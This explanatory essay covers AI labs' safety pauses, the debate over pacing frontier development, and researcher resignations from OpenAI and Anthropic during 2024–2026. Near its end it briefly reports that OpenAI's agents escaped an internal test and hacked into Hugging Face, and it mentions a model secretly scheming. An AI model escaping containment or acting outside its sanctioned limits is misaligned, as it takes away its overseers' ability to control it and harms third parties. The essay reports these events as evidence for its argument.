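On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the time would go into security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It would not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training that model.

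Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't easily check how much the delay set Anthropic back. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another answered that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Billow had raised a similar doubt on Sherman's show in May, when he attributed an earlier Anthropic delay partly to security and partly to a shortage of computing power.

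Even a genuine delay may change little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI could take over AI research, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that this six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and with it most of the work that leads to better models.

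The 14-day wait does more, because it applies again to each new frontier model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the low end of what Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by 126 days. Researchers lose little by waiting because they keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 37 days is about a tenth of a year.

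Critics who share Sherman's fears were unimpressed. The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour and proposing to slow to 50. He changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026).

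Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, eleven days after the company first sold shares to the public. One morning's trading can't show why the price rose. Sherman might welcome the rise as a sign that caution can be good for business, but it could equally mean that shareholders, like the forecasters, expected the measures to change very little.

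Anthropic's reporting on itself gives more support to the charge. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026 and said in November that the report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The error matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, and the company itself decides when it has crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR could make its criticism only because Anthropic had given it internal data, but the company then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

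An outsider with access can catch a misleading report but can't make the company act on the correction. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his own company was winning the race. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that he wanted slowdowns others could predict and verify, instead of ones a company announces as it goes along.

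Altman and Brockman published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. They suggested that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab must show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Four days later Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, though he offered to work with them. The proposal commits OpenAI to very little until its competitors agree to it.

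Sherman has not, as far as is known, said what he thinks of any of these November steps. His closest relevant remark came on *Warning Shots* at the end of May, when he said that a caution flag in motor racing slows every car from two hundred miles an hour to ten until the track is safe, and that the AI race has no such flag. By that standard, Anthropic has slowed only itself, and only a little, while OpenAI has offered to discuss a speed limit. A caution flag for AI would have to come from a law like the one Amodei now proposes, which would let the government block the training of a model whose safeguards had fallen behind its abilities.

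## What he draws from whistleblowers and departures

Outsiders can seldom check what a lab does between its announcements, so Sherman relies on people who have worked inside one. They have used models the public has not seen and heard how their managers talk about safety, and a few risked a lot of money to be free to describe what they saw and heard. He has been interested in them since his first weeks on air. In November 2023, according to the AI Risk Network, he and Roman Yampolskiy discussed how people who build frontier models can keep going to work knowing that they risk human extinction.

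A resignation is useful evidence when the person gives a reason, because the reason is first-hand testimony about an employer. It is stronger evidence if they gave something up to leave, and stronger still if they bring a document that others can read. But it can't show that most colleagues agree, or that a forecast of extinction is right. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Jad Tarifi, the entrepreneur pursuing AGI-enabled robots, was once a leader on Google's first generative AI team. Hinton's views came up more than once when Sherman interviewed Tarifi in February 2025. Both men had seen Google's work from the inside but reached very different conclusions.

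Inside knowledge may not change estimates of the risk much either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Most of those researchers did not work at frontier labs, yet their answers are not far from Hubinger's. Insiders do know more than anyone else about how the labs behave.

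### OpenAI in 2024

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike ran the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, as The Next Web recounts. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports the reasons Leike gave on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

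Leike's complaint supports the charge about promises more than any other testimony from that year, because anyone can compare it with a number OpenAI had announced. It gives less support to the charge that nobody should be building these systems, since before the end of May Leike had joined Anthropic, which was also building them. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Sutskever said as he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. He and Leike had led the same team and had presumably seen much the same things, but they described them very differently in public that week.

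Some of this may be politeness, and some of the silence around it may be due to contracts. That month Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI such powers and had his signature on them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so, and it released most former staff from the promise.

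Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left in April without signing. TIME puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. In 2026, Ladish cited Kokotajlo to Sherman as proof that some people do reach their limit, and the AI Risk Network describes him as having "reportedly walked away" from the money. More exactly, he was prepared to lose it, since OpenAI backed down a few weeks later. He couldn't have counted on that, so his refusal is still good evidence that he meant what he said. The silence of others who left doesn't show that they were content if the agreements allowed the company to take their savings for criticising it.

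In June, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that labs have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and they wanted ways to raise concerns anonymously and without reprisal. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that people at OpenAI were "recklessly racing to be the first there". Sherman makes his first charge in almost the same words. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo's remark. The question in its title is fair, because the letter described no incident that an outsider could investigate.

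Platformer also noted that most of OpenAI's staff seemed content. The previous November, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to resign unless the board brought Altman back. But many of them expected to sell shares soon, so their loyalty isn't reliable evidence either.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers had left by August. He could not speak for all of their reasons. One of them, the cofounder John Schulman, had said publicly that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving, and had praised the company's leaders for investing in that research. A count of departures does not distinguish his reasons for leaving from Leike's.

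The notes for Sherman's September 2024 interview with Buck Shlegeris link to a Senate hearing on "insiders' perspectives", which included testimony from Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman.

### The interview with Suchir Balaji's parents

Suchir Balaji was an OpenAI researcher who had worked on GPT-4 and on WebGPT, an earlier model that could search the web. He left the company in August 2024, and in October he publicly accused it of breaking copyright law. In an essay, he examined when generative AI qualifies for fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, and argued that OpenAI's practices harmed the people whose work it had used. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported the accusation alongside the resignation of Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and whose largely unrelated complaint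 was that no frontier lab was ready for AGI.

Balaji died in his San Francisco apartment in November 2024, aged 26. The medical examiner ruled the death a suicide. His parents, Poornima Rao and Balaji Ramamurthy, dispute the ruling. They commissioned a second autopsy, which they say points to a gunshot wound the first missed, and they also raise questions about other injuries and one toxicology result. Elon Musk and the congressman Ro Khanna called for further investigation. The authorities reaffirmed the ruling. In September 2025 Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he too believed Balaji had taken his own life, and called the death a great tragedy.

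Sherman interviewed the parents in April 2025 and titled the episode "Justice For Suchir". The episode notes describe an emotional interview and end with the parents' continuing push for "justice and truth", but they also include the official ruling and its reaffirmation. The notes are therefore fairer than the title, which assumes a wrong that the authorities did not find.

Balaji's grieving family could reasonably ask for a hearing, and Sherman gave them one. Their dispute with the medical examiner has no bearing on whether OpenAI's models are safe. Balaji's copyright argument has to be judged on his essay and the law. According to the notes, he also worried about AI's potential harm to humanity, but his public complaint was about copyright, so he fits poorly in a list of insiders who warned of extinction.

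### The resignations of 2026

In early 2026, Sherman and his co-hosts discussed a week of departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI in the AI Risk Network's *Engineers Are Quitting. AI Won’t Shut Down. Should We Be Worried?* They talked about why safety researchers were resigning and how profit and speed conflict with governance. The notes attribute no view on this to Sherman alone. *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, left that February with a letter warning of grave and growing danger.

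The AI Risk Network calls the departures of that week high-profile, but Jacob Coxon's drew far more attention. Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years researching how to train AI models, resigned from Anthropic in a long thread on X on 8 September 2026. The thread had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). Its message was familiar, and Lichtenberg (2026) asked in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why it had spread when so many earlier ones had not.

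According to Hajdari, Coxon wrote that AI's makers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Sherman has been saying something very similar since 2023, but he says the makers admit the danger openly, whereas Coxon accused executives of voicing it in private and toning it down for the press.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That answers the suspicion that he was talking up the company's technology to raise its value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he had attacked OpenAI too. Axios calls him a whistleblower, but he published no documents, alleged no broken rules, and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners".

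Coxon criticized OpenAI's culture, writing that its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. This second criticism is of the position all the labs are in, and it matches what Ladish told Sherman about incentives. Coxon's account of Anthropic therefore supports the charge of racing but gives almost no support to the charge of broken promises. He still criticized the company's bet as "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", which is close to Sherman's complaint about consent.

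Two people who still worked at Anthropic, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, backed him in public. Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the usual dismissal of departing staff as a disgruntled fringe is wrong, at least at Anthropic. But this is only his impression of his colleagues, and an anonymous staff survey would be much better evidence. Marks also said that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

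Forlini complained that Coxon never told the public what to do, but Coxon did tell the labs. He thought recent incidents had made agreements between American companies to pace their work "more viable", and that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be needed. He had in mind incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. An incident like that is stronger evidence than a resignation, because outsiders can examine what happened without trusting anyone's motives.

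David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, which followed by early October, was a more direct criticism of an employer. Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports, from which outsiders learn how it tests its models. Digital Market Reports (October 2026), in "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns", reported that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

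The record on that reply is mixed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated the hacking incidents. OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Robinson's word "broken" is a judgment, and without the details behind it, readers can't tell how much of the fault lay in the reports he oversaw.

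Anthropic's leadership addressed Coxon's concerns, though not Coxon directly, when Amodei called for a slowdown the same month. Executives at both companies have also argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, since stronger models usually seem to follow their users' intentions better, but they accept that a stronger model's failures can do more damage. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that making future AI safe would take more powerful AI, but that racing towards models that build their own successors was risky. He favoured voluntary slowing and binding rules.

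### Whether anyone listened

Sherman's third charge is that the labs ignore these warnings. OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams is his best evidence. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and lost its AGI Readiness team that October, when Brundage resigned. It disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". By August Achiam had left, along with Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

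OpenAI, quoted by The Next Web, defends its latest reorganisation by saying it gives safety work a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. That could be true, since a researcher who sits with the people building a model may catch a problem earlier than a separate team would. But she may also find it harder to object when her manager is responsible for the launch date.

"Unheeded" is too strong a word for these warnings, since some of them led to changes. OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement agreements within weeks of the reporting on them. AIWI, which supports AI insiders who want to speak out, links Kokotajlo's resignation to the "right to warn" letter and notes that California's SB 53 now protects whistleblowers. The law would have done little for Coxon, who had general fears but no violation to report. Labs and legislators have been more willing to let employees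 speak than to act on what they say about the speed of the work.

### Leaving or staying

In an essay on 8 October 2026, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", Yoshua Bengio, whom Sherman had once put on "Team Save Us", urged safety-minded employees to quit. Coxon had been milder, asking his former colleagues whether to keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or to call for different conditions.

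The case for leaving is that these employees help the companies they fear. Their research can make models easier to sell, and their presence reassures recruits and regulators that the company employs responsible people. After leaving, they can criticise the companies without a manager's approval. Ladish thinks most worried employees instead stay and keep making frontier AI a little more advanced, which Sherman found hard to understand in 2023.

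On the other hand, somebody has to be at the lab when a model misbehaves. In 2024 Sherman asked Shlegeris how the system that is supposed to save the world would work if a lab caught a model scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. That system would work badly if everyone inclined to raise the alarm had resigned. Alignment researchers also need access to the newest models, which few employers outside the labs can offer. Hubinger and Marks showed that, at Anthropic at least, people can say alarming things in public and keep their jobs.

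Bengio's advice is much easier to accept for employees who train models than for those who work on safety. Coxon worked on training models, so by leaving he stopped contributing to the part of the business he thought dangerous, although Anthropic could hire a replacement. When an alignment researcher resigns, the company loses safety work and can go on training models without it.

It would also work better if many people followed it at once. In November 2023, OpenAI staff threatened to resign together unless Altman was reinstated as chief executive, and he was back in less than a week.
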